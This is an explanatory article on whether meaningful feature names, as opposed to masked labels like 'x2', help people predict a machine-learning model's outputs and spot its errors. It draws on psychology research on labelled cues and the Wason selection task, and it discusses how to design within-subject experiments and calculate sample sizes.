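# Whether meaningful feature names help people interpret a machine-learning model

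## What changes when a model's inputs lose their names

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer has worked out from past examples. It takes in facts about a case and returns an output, such as a price, a diagnosis or a loan decision. Each input, such as a person's income or the number of bathrooms in an apartment, is called a feature. Features normally have names, which people read when they apply, check or dispute a model's outputs.

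A model gives exactly the same result whether a column is headed "missed payments" or "x2". A researcher can therefore change what a reader knows about a model without changing the model, and test whether people with meaningful names make fewer or different errors when they work out what it does, and whether they are better at telling if it is right. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Need for Interpretable Features* that models are "only as interpretable as their features". They had introduced models to social workers, doctors and security analysts, among others, and confusion about the features was a major obstacle in every field. However, that experience was not a test of what happens when the names are removed.

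### A loan model, shown twice

For example, a bank might use a small model to score loan applications. Each feature is a yes-or-no question. A "yes" adds the points in the table, and the bank approves the loan if the total is 1 or more.

| Named inputs | Masked inputs | Points | Points after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above 40,000 | x1 | +2 | +2 |
| Missed payment in the past year | x2 | −3 | +3 |
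| More than two years in the same job | x3 | +1 | +1 |

Suppose an applicant earns 50,000, missed a payment last spring and has been in the same job for three years. The score is 2 − 3 + 1 = 0, one point short, so the bank refuses. A second reader sees the features only as x1, x2 and x3, and the applicant has all three. This reader has to avoid confusing x2 with x3, but otherwise does the same sum and also answers "refuse".

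If the −3 becomes +3, the same applicant scores 6 and gets the loan, and both readers can calculate this too. Three yes-or-no features allow eight possible applicants, and the change reverses the decision for the four who missed a payment. Absurdly, a person with a low income, a new job and no missed payments scores 0 and does not get the loan, but would score 3 and get it by missing a payment.

A reader who sees the feature names has reason to object to +3. Somebody may have flipped a sign when copying out the model, or the past examples may have been faulty. A reader who sees only x2 has no reason to object to +3, and had no reason to accept −3 either. This second reader could get all eight applicants right under both versions and never suspect that one of them was nonsense.

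### Predicting the model and finding it wrong

The example separates two abilities that are often both called "understanding". Simulation accuracy is how often a person correctly says what the model will output for a given case. The measure comes from a task that Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call forward simulation in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. People see an input and an explanation and must give the model's output, "regardless of the true output". A reader is therefore correct to answer "approve" for the applicant with the missed payment under the changed model. Researchers usually report the share of right answers. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), for example, participants who saw fully correct explanations averaged 0.69, and a fall of 0.10 would have meant two more mistakes in 20 trials.

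Error detection is how well a person can tell a model's wrong outputs or rules from its right ones. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, use symbols to distinguish this from simulating the model. Let f be the true relation between a case X and its correct answer, and let g be the model. The model is wrong on X when f(X) ≠ g(X). To simulate the model, a person needs only g, which may be on the page. To find its errors, the person also needs some idea of f, which has to come from outside the model. Nobody at the bank fully knows f for loans, because nobody knows who will repay, but a reader who sees the feature names knows a little about f, enough to say that a missed payment is a bad sign.

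Such beliefs are prior knowledge, meaning what a person believes about the domain before seeing the model. Chen and colleagues, who call this "intuition", divide it into relevance (whether a feature should count at all) and mechanism (how it should affect the outcome). The +3 conflicts with intuitions about mechanism. A loan model that gave points for the applicant's shoe size would conflict with intuitions about relevance. A reader who saw only "x4" would notice neither problem. Chen and colleagues argue formally that an explanation derived from the model alone can help someone without such intuitions predict what the model will do, but cannot help them recognize its mistakes. They illustrate this with an alien who sorts texts by topic without knowing any human language. If an explanation highlights the word "basketball", the alien can learn that the model links this string to the sports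 category, but not whether the link is sensible. The argument concerns single cases and a perfectly rational reader, so it sets a limit on what is possible and does not predict how actual people behave.

Masked readers can still catch one kind of mistake. If the system printed "approved" beside a score of 0, anybody who could add would notice. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, call the check for this kind of slip verification, and class it among the tasks that need nothing beyond the explanation. Spotting when a system is about to make a mistake about the world belongs to another class, for which people need facts about the world too. Names matter most for the latter. (A masked reader could also learn from feedback, if the researcher revealed which borrowers had in fact repaid, but that knowledge would owe nothing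 to the names.)

People's prior knowledge may be false, and a feature's name can then lead them to raise a bad objection. One child-welfare expert who worked with Zytek and colleagues saw that a model lowered a family's risk score when both parents' dates of birth were missing, "which I can't imagine is protective". The name gave the expert a reasonable doubt to investigate, but the model may still have been right, because missing dates might be associated with lower risk for some administrative reason.

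People who can predict a model's output well are not always good at correcting its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 1,250 people to estimate New York apartment prices, most of them with the help of a model. The model had either two features or eight, and participants either saw how much each feature added to the price or saw a black box. Those who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. Participants then saw an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because it added \$350,000 for every bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. Participants who saw the workings of either model corrected this mistake less than those with a black box. The result held up with 750 new participants and lower prices. It nearly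 vanished in a further experiment when an on-screen note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, so the most likely cause is that the extra detail kept people from noticing this themselves. Every participant saw proper feature names, so the experiment is no evidence about naming, but it does show that error detection has to be measured separately from the ability to predict a model's output.

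Names can also affect simulation accuracy, depending on how much of the model a person sees. People who can see the points table can predict the model's decisions mostly by arithmetic. In many experiments, however, participants can't see the rule and must infer it from past decisions, so they fill the gaps with what they already believe about missed payments. Those beliefs would help them predict the original loan model's decisions but hurt with the changed model, where people who see the names may well keep expecting refusals.

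### Four ways to mask a feature

Named inputs are features shown to users under names they understand. Masked inputs are the same features shown without meaningful names, for example as x1. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, count a feature as understandable when people feel that they grasp what it means and how it is measured, and also see why it might be relevant to the outcome. A name therefore gives users both a meaning and an expected direction, for example that a higher income makes a loan safer. It also gives them a plausible range. They can tell that an age of 212 is a typing error, but not whether 212 is unusual for x1.

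Meaningful names are also easier to remember. *Towards theoretically understanding how long-term memory semantics can support working memory performance*, a review of memory research, reports that people recall more words than non-words in immediate tests, and known words better than unknown ones. Familiar sound patterns also help, so meaning may not explain the whole difference.

The simplest way to mask a feature's name is to replace it with a letter. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, wanted to keep domain knowledge out of their experiment, so they trained models on artificial data and gave people inputs such as "a: −85, b: −17". Letters remove meaning, direction, range and most of what makes a name easy to remember. They may also make a page slower to read. *Understanding Digits in Identifier Names* (2022) reports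 an earlier finding that programmers understood code 19% faster when its identifiers, the names of variables and functions, were whole words rather than letters or abbreviations. A reader who does worse with "x2" may therefore be hindered as much by the notation as by the lack of knowledge. Letters also don't always remove all meaning. *How Developers Choose Names* (2021) notes that even a single letter can convey meaning if the programmer picks the right one, so a loan model that used "i" for income would be only partly masked.

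Replacing a feature's name with an invented word, such as "velm" for "missed payment", removes its meaning and any hint of the direction or range of its values, but the new name can still be easy to read and remember. Narayanan and colleagues invented the antibiotic names Aerove, Adenon and Athoxin, which all start with the first letter of their category, so that they would be about as easy to handle as the food names in a parallel task. Those names were for the system's recommendations, not its inputs, but the same method would work for features. However, an invented word can sound like a real one and give a hint that the researcher did not intend.

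A fictional domain keeps ordinary feature names but applies them in an unfamiliar world. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) had people recommend meals and medicines to aliens, with a different alien for each question. Participants knew what rain and vegetables were, but not what this particular alien liked to eat in the rain. This keeps the names meaningful and easy to remember while removing people's expectations about the direction of each feature's effect. It may not remove them completely, since someone who reads "antibiotics" on an alien's chart still has some idea of what antibiotics are for.

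A more realistic way to hide what features mean is to use real technical terms that the user doesn't know. In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) took an app that judges whether a drinker is over the legal limit to drive and turned it into one that judges whether a chemical is safe to handle, keeping the values and logic of the cases. Units of alcohol became pH, body weight became an occupational exposure limit, and a full or empty stomach became a "PNEC rating" of EC50 or EC10. Most people have a view on ten units of alcohol but not on a pH of 10. Celar and Byrne therefore expected errors to be harder to spot in the chemical version, since an explanation that cites a PNEC rating may look plausible to someone who has no knowledge to check it against.

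This way of hiding the names also has problems. The duration of drinking became "exposure duration", and people can still guess that longer is worse. The topic and the question changed along with the names, so the names alone may not explain a difference between the two apps. People may also look up unfamiliar terms or guess what they mean. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024; XAI is short for explainable AI) describes a pre-study in which 80 computer science students worked with the medical features of a diabetes dataset. Some said they had searched online for information or guessed, and the researchers switched to a dataset with more familiar features for the main study.

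Whether an input counts as named or masked therefore depends on the reader. A toxicologist would read "PNEC" as the predicted no-effect concentration and have firm expectations about it. Some everyday words, though, leave it unclear what the input measures. In an example from Rossberg and colleagues, a bank rejects a loan because the applicant's "income" and "character" were too low, but only "income" has an obvious measure.

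### The same people or different people

In a within-subject design, each participant takes part in every condition, so each person would work with both named and masked inputs. This largely cancels out differences in skill or patience between people, but what someone learns in one condition can affect their answers in the next. Researchers try to limit this effect, called carryover, by varying the order of the conditions.

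In a between-subject design, one group sees the feature names and a different group sees masks instead. Nothing learned in one condition can carry over to the other, but the study needs more participants to distinguish the effect of masking from chance differences between the groups.

An experiment that makes both between-subject and within-subject comparisons is easy to misdescribe. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of names between subjects. One group saw a person's education and age labelled as such, and another saw them labelled "feature A" and "feature B". The experiment also compared answers by the same people, but those comparisons were between explanations that fitted or contradicted the participants' beliefs, and all of those explanations used named features.

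No published experiment appears to have shown the same people a single machine-learning model with its inputs named and then masked. The closest evidence comes from comparisons like those of Chen and colleagues and Celar and Byrne, in which separate groups judged matching cases with familiar or unfamiliar features. Experiments on written rules and computer programs also vary names, but those rules and programs were not learned from data. Studies that mask every input measure how well people manage without names, but they have no named version for comparison. Ratings and interviews record what users think of features, but how well people think they understand something can be a poor predictor of how well they perform.

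## Why names could help or mislead: research on reasoning and judgement

Psychologists have compared familiar with unfamiliar content for more than fifty years, mostly in logic puzzles and prediction tasks. Their results suggest several ways a feature's name could change people's answers about a machine-learning model, although they were not studying such models.

A name is easier to remember than a symbol, suggests whether a feature counts for or against an applicant, and can bring counterexamples to mind, such as a rich applicant who often pays late. It can also lead people to answer from their own beliefs, saying what the bank should do with an applicant instead of what the model will do.

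### Labelled and unlabelled cues

In cue-learning experiments, people predict an outcome from a few pieces of information, or cues, and usually see the right answer after each prediction. The cues are only partly reliable, so nobody can be right every time. The researcher chooses the formula that connects the cues to the outcome, and so can change the labels without changing the formula. The task resembles working out a hidden model from its past decisions, except that participants think they are predicting something in the world. Holzworth's (1999) *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* lists 315 publications on such tasks, several of which tested the effect of labels.

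Muchinsky and Dudycha (1975) gave 160 undergraduates a task much like the bank's. In one version, they predicted a loan applicant's "credit score" from "average monthly debt" and "average number of creditors". In the other, the labels were "criterion", "Cue 1" and "Cue 2". People did significantly better with the meaningful labels, both when the cues predicted the outcome loosely (a multiple correlation of 0.52) and when they predicted it closely (0.92). The one exception was that, in the more predictable task, meaningful labels did not significantly improve consistency, which is how steadily people apply their own rule from case to case.

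The experiment also showed that people have expectations about unlabelled cues. Participants who saw "Cue 1" and "Cue 2" did better when higher values meant a higher outcome than when they meant a lower one. With meaningful labels, the two directions were about equally easy. Other studies that Holzworth summarises found the same preference for positive relations. Brehmer (1974) concluded from five experiments that people have a ranking of possible rules, try the likeliest first, and think of a rising straight line sooner than a falling one. In two experiments by Schmitt and Dudycha (1975), 80 undergraduates failed to learn negative relations at all. A person who had to infer the bank's rule from past decisions might therefore start by assuming that x2 counts in an applicant's favour. For the original loan model that is wrong, and the name "missed payment" would correct it. (Most of these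 experiments used numerical cues, so the preference may be weaker for yes-or-no features.)

However, expected direction can't be the only reason labels help. In the lending task, most people would expect more debt and more creditors to mean a lower score, yet people with meaningful labels learned the opposite relation about equally well. In Muchinsky's dissertation (1973), which used the same labels, achievement was higher when more creditors meant a better score. But Muchinsky and Dudycha (1974) reported that people had difficulty developing a consistent strategy when the labels made no sense.

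Sniezek (1986) compared labels that fitted the true relation with labels that contradicted it. In one experiment, 60 undergraduates had to learn which of two cues mattered more. In the other, 89 had to learn whether a single cue raised or lowered the outcome. Fitting labels gave people the best knowledge of the rule in both experiments. Contradictory labels were worse than fitting ones, but compared with abstract labels they made predictions more consistent in the two-cue task and improved knowledge of the rule in the one-cue task. Neutral labels, which had content but implied no particular relation, also improved knowledge in the one-cue task.

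According to Holzworth, Sniezek's explanation is that labels make rules easier to recall and reduce the number of strategies people try. People can also reinterpret a label that doesn't seem to fit. Someone who learns that applicants with many creditors get better scores might decide that many lenders must have trusted those applicants. Warg and Brehmer reached a similar result, judging by the title of their 1982 report, *Both congruent and incongruent task contents facilitate learning of probabilistic inference tasks*. A misleading name may therefore be better than no name when people get enough feedback to correct their first impression, but someone who reads a model's explanation once, with no feedback, can't correct it this way.

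Labels also seem to help people apply a rule they already know. Koele (1980) studied 60 students who had to learn curved relations, which are harder to learn than straight lines. Meaningful labels made the students' predictions more consistent, but the predictions showed no better knowledge of the rule. When Koele questioned the students afterwards, those who had seen meaningful labels knew more about the rule. Koele suggested that they could not use what they knew, or that the questions had made them aware of it. One would expect the gain in consistency if labels mainly help people remember.

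Content does not always help. In experiments by Brehmer and Kuylenstierna (1980), people behaved the same way whether the task had no content or had content suggesting that the cues were unreliable. But this content only gave people reason to expect some error. It did not indicate the direction of a cue's relationship to the outcome, so the result is not evidence against labels that do.

Adelman (1981) compared two kinds of feedback given to 60 undergraduates. Some saw only the right answers, while others got cognitive feedback, which describes how the cues relate to the outcome and how the person has been using them. Cognitive feedback led to better predictions when the content of the task gave no hint about these relations, but the right answers alone worked just as well when the content fitted the true relations. In the second case, people had apparently learned from the labels much of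 what cognitive feedback would have taught them. If this carries over to machine-learning models, an explanation of how each feature counts should be most useful to people who see masked inputs.

People can score well with labelled cues without learning from the task. Hendrix and Dudycha (1981) gave 150 people 200 trials each, and found that those with labelled cues could predict very well with no instruction about the cues and no feedback, so they must have already known the rule. Camerer (1981) found that labels were crucial for learning an especially difficult kind of rule, in which the effect of one cue reverses depending on the value of another. But people also used many cues and combinations that came from the labels and from chance patterns rather than from any real relation in the data.

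### The four-card puzzle

The Wason selection task is a logic puzzle that tests whether people look for counterexamples. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because only a card with a D and a number other than 3 would break the rule. The 3 is irrelevant, since the rule does not say that every 3 has a D behind it.

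Jacobs, Smith-Spark and Newton (2024), in *The Roles of Rule Type and Word Term in the Deductive Reasoning*, report that only about 10% of people solved the original abstract version. The typical mistake is to choose D and 3, the two cards that the rule mentions. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, cite a study in which even academic mathematicians got fewer than half of such problems right.

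People do much better with some familiar rules. If the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16", many more people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. In a postal version described in *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, letters to the United States need at least 90 cents in stamps. More people see that they should turn over the letter to the United States and the one with a 50-cent stamp, although the logic is the same as with D and 3.

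However, familiarity alone does not ensure good reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues note that several studies found poor performance even with plausible rules. In their own experiment, people had to choose exactly two cards, so a random choice had a one-in-six chance of being right. Participants did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, but overall they did not significantly beat chance. Only the slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on the realistic rules, and they stayed near chance on the arbitrary rules. These participants may have been more careful people, so the result doesn't prove that extra time would have helped other participants.

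Easily pictured words may help too. Jacobs and colleagues gave card problems to 57 adults, 26 of them with dyslexia, and varied the words on the cards. People with and without dyslexia were right more often when the words were easy to picture and of average frequency. One possible reason is that such words are stored in memory both as words and as images. The researchers had expected vivid words to distract people, as earlier research had suggested.

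Checking a claim about a model has the same structure as the card puzzle. To test the claim that the bank's model refuses everyone with a missed payment, a reader has to look for someone with a missed payment whom the model approved. A reader who sees only "if x2, then refuse" may be more likely to search the refusals for cases of x2, which can never disprove the claim.

Familiar content can also stop people from accepting an invalid argument. The statements "if an applicant has a missed payment, the model refuses" and "the model refused this applicant" do not imply that the applicant missed a payment. Anyone who knows what the features mean can think of another reason for the refusal, such as a low income. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* cites earlier findings that people accept this kind of argument more often when the content is abstract, because counterexamples are harder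 to think of.

### Why familiar rules help

Psychologists still disagree about why people find the drinking rule easier than the rule about letters and numbers. *On selecting evidence to test hypotheses* describes 16 theories of the card puzzle, some based on the meaning of the rule and others on formal logic, mental shortcuts, probability or reasoning rules for particular kinds of content.

One well-known theory is that humans evolved a special ability to reason about social rules, which helps them solve the card puzzle when it is about under-age drinking but not when it is abstract. If that were the full explanation, feature names would help little with most models, because a relation like the one between income and loan approval is not a social rule that an applicant could break. Lampinen and colleagues object that such theories explain only the card puzzle, while content affects many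 other kinds of reasoning. They also gave their problems to language models, which learn by predicting text and have no built-in mechanism for social rules. Content affected the models' answers in the same direction as people's. A special mechanism is therefore less needed to explain the effect, but humans may still have one, because the models may have picked up human habits from the text they learned from.

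Johnson-Laird and Wason proposed another theory in 1970, centred on counterexamples. As Khemlani (2018) summarises it in *50 years of the selection task*, intuition leads people to cases that match the rule, while deliberation leads them to cases that could break it. Familiar content could help by making a case that breaks the rule easy to picture. In *The Wason Selection Task*, Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017) tested this theory and its rivals against hundreds of earlier experiments. For each experiment, they simulated 10,000 others in which people chose each card independently of the others. Real choices were more patterned than the simulated ones, which is evidence against any theory that treats the cards separately. Only two of the remaining theories predicted how often people chose each combination of cards, and the 1970 theory fitted the data better than the other.

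Kellen and Klauer disputed this conclusion. According to *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020), they argued that the winning model often fails to fit the data and is non-identifiable, meaning that different settings can produce the same results. They thought psychologists were still far from narrowing down the theories. Ragni and Johnson-Laird replied that their analysis of 228 experiments had eliminated all but one of the 15 later theories.

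*Optimal data selection* argues more radically that most people make no mistake in the abstract version. It holds that they choose evidence according to how it should change their confidence in the rule, rather than trying to disprove the rule by logic, and that the most common choices are rational by that standard. If this is right, the low scores partly reflect a disagreement about what counts as a good answer.

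The familiar versions of the card puzzle also change the question. People given letters and numbers have to find out whether a rule is true, while people given drinkers or postage accept the rule and look for violations. The puzzle is therefore good evidence that content matters, but weaker evidence that changing only the names of a task's features would have the same effect. Celar and Byrne's two apps have a similar problem.

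### Answering from belief

People often judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. For example, when told that all students read and that some people who read write essays, many people accept the conclusion that some students write essays. If "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", far fewer accept that some students are professors. Neither conclusion follows, because the readers who write essays or are professors might all be non-students. Lampinen and colleagues, who give this example, report that participants in an experiment by Evans and others accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions 90% of the time. People also rejected some valid arguments because the conclusions were unbelievable, but this effect was weaker.

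Lampinen and colleagues found the same bias with new arguments. When the arguments contained invented words, which nobody could have beliefs about, participants leaned slightly towards calling them valid but still paid some attention to the logic. The bias nearly disappeared when the reasoning was easy. When told to suppose that puddles are bigger than seas, most people correctly concluded that seas are smaller than puddles, and belief had no significant effect on accuracy. Belief should therefore distort people's answers less when a model has three features, like the bank's, than when it has thirty.

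Labels can mislead even people who have been told how each variable relates to the outcome. In *Do labels mislead?* (1971), Miller asked 444 people, divided among nine conditions, to predict the examination results of 90 students from three scores. Miller told everyone how each score correlated with the result: +0.48 for a mid-term test, −0.32 for an essay and +0.18 for a test of coolness in examinations. One condition had the true labels, and in the others the labels were missing or false. People made worse predictions when the labels logically conflicted with the correlations than when they fitted well. Every group showed this effect except the 49 statisticians, who also predicted more accurately than the 49 clinicians and the two groups of first-year students.

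Of the cue-label experiments, this one comes closest to showing people a model, because participants were given the relevant numbers instead of having to discover them. As Holzworth describes it, however, the main comparison was between conflicting and fitting labels. The experiment therefore shows that a misleading name is worse than a good one, but not that it is worse than a masked one.

Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) gave people a decision rule that was right 70% of the time. Those who had expertise, or thought they had, used the rule less than others did and made worse judgements as a result. Familiar feature names could have a similar effect by making people feel like experts.

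The meanings of words can interfere with reasoning even when people have no prior beliefs about the problem. Jacobs and colleagues describe an experiment by Bacon and others in which English-speaking students solved logic problems about golfers and surfers, then problems of the same form with Welsh words they did not understand. Students with dyslexia did worse with the English words. Bacon and others thought these students reasoned in spatial images, and later work suggested that the pictures called up by familiar words had interfered.

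### When belief helps and when it hurts

A simple formula can show how these effects combine. It is an original illustration and not a finding from any of the studies above. Suppose that a person is predicting a model's outputs. With probability w they answer from prior knowledge, and otherwise they answer from reading the model. Let r be how often they are right when they read the model, and p how often their beliefs match what the model does. Their simulation accuracy is then

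(1 − w)r + wp

which can also be written as r + w(p − r). If masked inputs keep w at 0, accuracy with masks is simply r. If names raise w and change nothing else, they help when p is greater than r and hurt when it is smaller.

In the loan example, someone might believe that a bank refuses everyone with a missed payment and approves everyone else. The original model's decisions match this belief for seven of the eight possible applicants, so p is about 0.88. The changed model, which rewards missed payments, matches it for only three, so p falls to about 0.38. The person's beliefs are the same in both cases, so p depends on the model as well as the person. Whether a set of names is helpful therefore also depends on which model they describe.

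The table uses the rounder values p = 0.9 and p = 0.3, with r = 0.75 for masked inputs. In the last column, r rises to 0.85 because names also make the model easier to read, for example by keeping people from mixing up the features.

| How often belief matches the model | Masked inputs (w = 0) | Names raise w to 0.4 | Names also raise r to 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
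| p = 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

When reading is easier, names can break even with less accurate beliefs. With r at 0.85 and w at 0.4, they break even when p is 0.6, compared with 0.75 before. But easier reading can't always make up for false beliefs. If p is 0.3 and people still answer from belief 40% of the time, even perfect reading would raise their score to only 0.72, which is below the score with masks. Lowering w would then be more useful, perhaps by reminding people that the question is about what the model will do.

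The formula assumes that people are equally likely to fall back on belief in every case. The contrast between the puddles and the harder arguments suggests that they do so more when reading is difficult, in which case the formula underestimates their accuracy with names. Suppose that half the cases are easy, with r = 1, and half are hard, with r = 0.5, so the average is still 0.75. If people use belief in 80% of the hard cases and none of the easy ones, w is still 0.4 overall. If belief is right in 60% of the hard cases, the simple formula predicts that accuracy will fall to 0.69, but it actually rises to 0.79 because belief is more accurate than guessing in those cases.

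People may also blend belief with evidence rather than switch between them. Alloy and Tabachnik (1984), whose review Holzworth includes, argued that people judge whether two things go together using both prior expectations and the evidence. Heit, in *Belief Revision in Models of Category Learning*, had people learn about new categories they already had beliefs about, and measured the bias from those beliefs separately from their sensitivity to the new information. Separating the two would also be useful in studies of feature names, because a single average can hide both effects. If a researcher tested only sensible models, names would seem to help even if participants had hardly read the models.

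## How to compare the same people with named and masked inputs

Showing the same people one model twice, once with named inputs and once with masked inputs, would fail as a comparison. People who had seen the loan model with names would recognise x2 in the symbol version by its −3 and could answer from memory. Lane's *The Problem of Carryover Effects* gives a similar example from memory research. A surprise memory test works only once, because people who have taken one will expect another. An experiment that relies on surprise therefore needs separate groups.

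A researcher can use many models and show each person every model only once, with its inputs either named or masked. The researcher then compares that person's errors on the named models with their errors on the masked ones.

### Matched models in rotation

The models have to be matched, with the same structure and difficulty but different content. For example, the loan model could be paired with one that decides whether to water a garden. Dry soil adds 2 points, rain in the forecast subtracts 3 and a hot day adds 1, and the sprinkler comes on if the total is 1 or more. The arithmetic is the same as for loans. People would soon memorize the answers if every model used these numbers, so the researcher has to vary them. Points of +3, −5 and +2 with a pass mark of 2 give the same pattern of decisions.

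*TalkToModel* (2022) describes a similar precaution. Participants explored a model through conversation and through a dashboard, and answered a different block of questions with each. The blocks covered similar concepts to keep them about equally hard, but used different numbers in the questions so that people could not reuse their answers.

Some models will still be easier than others, so the researcher can rotate them, showing each one with named inputs to some people and masked inputs to others. The table shows a rotation for 16 models in four sets of four. Half of the models are flawed, like the loan model that rewards missed payments.

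| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | named, sound | named, flawed | masked, sound | masked, flawed |
| Set B | named, flawed | masked, sound | masked, flawed | named, sound |
| Set C | masked, sound | masked, flawed | named, sound | named, flawed |
| Set D | masked, flawed | named, sound | named, flawed | masked, sound |

Every group sees all 16 models, and every model appears in all four forms across the groups, so an easy set of models helps each form equally. This arrangement, called a Latin square, requires few extra participants. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, simulated a simpler rotation with two groups, in which one set of materials was so much easier that the effect doubled in one group and vanished in the other. The experiment needed no more people to detect the average effect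 than if the sets had been equally hard.

The questions must be the same for named and masked models. To measure simulation accuracy, the researcher could show people five cases per model and ask them to predict the model's decision in each. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also had people rate their confidence in each guess on a five-point scale, and the researcher could do the same here. After the five cases, people would decide whether to accept the model or report it as faulty. Each person would make 80 predictions, 40 with named inputs and 40 with masked inputs, and give 16 verdicts.

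### Order and carryover

Half of each group should start with the eight named models and half with the eight masked ones, which is called counterbalancing. Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, explain the need for it with an experiment on background music. If everyone solves problems in silence first and with music second, they may do better the second time because of practice or worse because of fatigue, so nobody can tell whether the music mattered.

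*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports a test in which 25 people read two kinds of chart of a bike-rental model. They answered 54% of questions correctly with the new kind and 34% with the older kind. But everyone saw the new charts first, after a warm-up that used only those charts, and the paper warns that neither the order nor the difficulty of the data was counterbalanced. The new charts may well be easier to read, but the 20-point gap could also be partly due to the warm-up or fatigue.

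Counterbalancing removes the effects of practice and fatigue if they are the same in both orders. In a naming experiment, carryover may well be unequal, because only people who have already seen a model's names can tell what its symbols stand for. Using a different model each time prevents this, but people may still learn from the named models that there is usually one bad sign with a large penalty, and look for it among the symbols. Starting with masked inputs could also affect how people treat named ones. They have to read the points when the inputs are masked, and if they keep this habit when names appear, they will rely less on belief, which lowers w in the formula (1 − w)r + wp.

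Suppose names reduce errors from 30% to 20%. People who start with named inputs learn something that helps them later, so they get only 26% of the masked questions wrong. People who start with masked inputs learn nothing that helps them with named ones, so they still get 20% of the named questions wrong. In the first half of the session, names appear to reduce errors by 10 percentage points, which is correct. In the second half, they appear to reduce errors by only 6 points, so the average is 8.

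*Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) gives the general rule. If τ is the true effect and δ is the difference in average carryover between the two orders, the first half of the session measures τ, the second half measures τ + δ, and the two halves together measure τ + δ/2. In the example, τ is 10 and δ is −4. Carryover doesn't bias the result if it is equal in both orders. If practice had saved everyone 3 points in the second half, the result would still have been 10.

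Researchers often test for a carryover gap and combine the two halves if they don't find one. Liu and Zhang advise against this because the test for a gap is usually weaker than the test for the effect itself. In their example survey experiment, 453 people rated their support for spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor" on a three-point scale. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a wording effect of 0.20 points, but a carryover gap had to be 0.34 points to have the same chance of being detected. Finding no gap may therefore just mean the experiment had too few participants. Liu and Zhang recommend that researchers explain why they expect the gap to be small and report how large it would have to be to overturn the result.

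Experts disagree about whether the design is worth the risk. Liu and Zhang endorse it, and found that most conclusions in the published studies they reanalysed would survive a plausible gap. Ho and Min do not recommend it for estimating average effects unless practical constraints require it, since nobody can verify in advance that carryover will cancel out. But using separate groups does not remove context either, because people bring it with them from outside the laboratory (Greenwald, 1976). Data Colada, a blog about research methods, notes that the effect itself may also depend on the design. People who see both kinds of input may realise what the masks are hiding and try harder to work it out.

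### How many people the experiment needs

The main attraction of testing the same people twice is that it takes fewer of them. Say that people make 20% errors with named inputs and 30% with masked inputs, so the difference Δ is 0.10. The standard deviation σ of people's scores is 0.15 in each condition, and the correlation ρ between a person's two scores is 0.5. The researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the 5% significance level, which correspond to the constants 0.84 and 1.96. With a normal approximation, the total numbers of people are

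within-subject: N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ²(1 − ρ) / Δ² ≈ 17.7

between-subject: N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4σ² / Δ² ≈ 70.6

After rounding up, the within-subject experiment needs about 18 people and the between-subject experiment about 72, or 36 in each group. (An exact calculation for a t-test adds about two people to each total.)

The ratio of the two numbers is 2/(1 − ρ), which is 4 here. Lakens (2016) explains both parts in *Why Within-Subject Designs Require Fewer Participants than Between-Subject Designs*. The 2 comes from each person providing two scores, and the 1 − ρ from people who do well in one condition tending to do well in the other, which makes the differences between their scores vary less than they would if the scores were unrelated.

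Eighteen people is probably too few. In the replication data that Brysbaert examined, correlations between conditions were above 0.8 for reaction times, but only 0.35 and 0.55 in a test of how well people remembered repeated items. Simulation accuracy is probably more like the memory test. With a correlation of 0.35, the naming experiment would need 23 people. The assumed effect is also large, at two-thirds of a standard deviation. Brysbaert suggests 0.4 as a typical value in psychology, which here would mean that names help by 6 points instead of 10. Detecting that would take 52 people tested twice, or 200 in separate groups. Four groups with two orders each make eight combinations, so filling them equally would take at least 24 people even under the original assumptions.

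A sample of only 18 people leaves little protection against carryover. If the researcher came to distrust the second half of the session, the first half would still be a valid between-subject experiment, but it would compare nine people with nine others and have only about a 29% chance of detecting the difference. By Liu and Zhang's method, if the observed difference were exactly 10 points, a carryover gap of about 6 points in the wrong direction would make the result non-significant. It would therefore be sensible to recruit many more people than the minimum.

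### Sound models and flawed models

Testing only sound models would overstate how much names help, and testing only flawed ones would overstate how much they harm. The researcher therefore has to show every participant both kinds of model, each with named and masked inputs, and report the effect of names separately for sound and flawed models. If names raised scores by 10 points on sound models and lowered them by 10 points on flawed ones, the overall average would show no effect.

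The number of people needed depends on the pattern of effects. By Brysbaert's estimates, 27 people would be enough to detect the contrast if names had equal and opposite effects of 0.4 standard deviations on the two kinds of model. If names had this effect on one kind and none on the other, establishing the whole pattern would take about 110 people.

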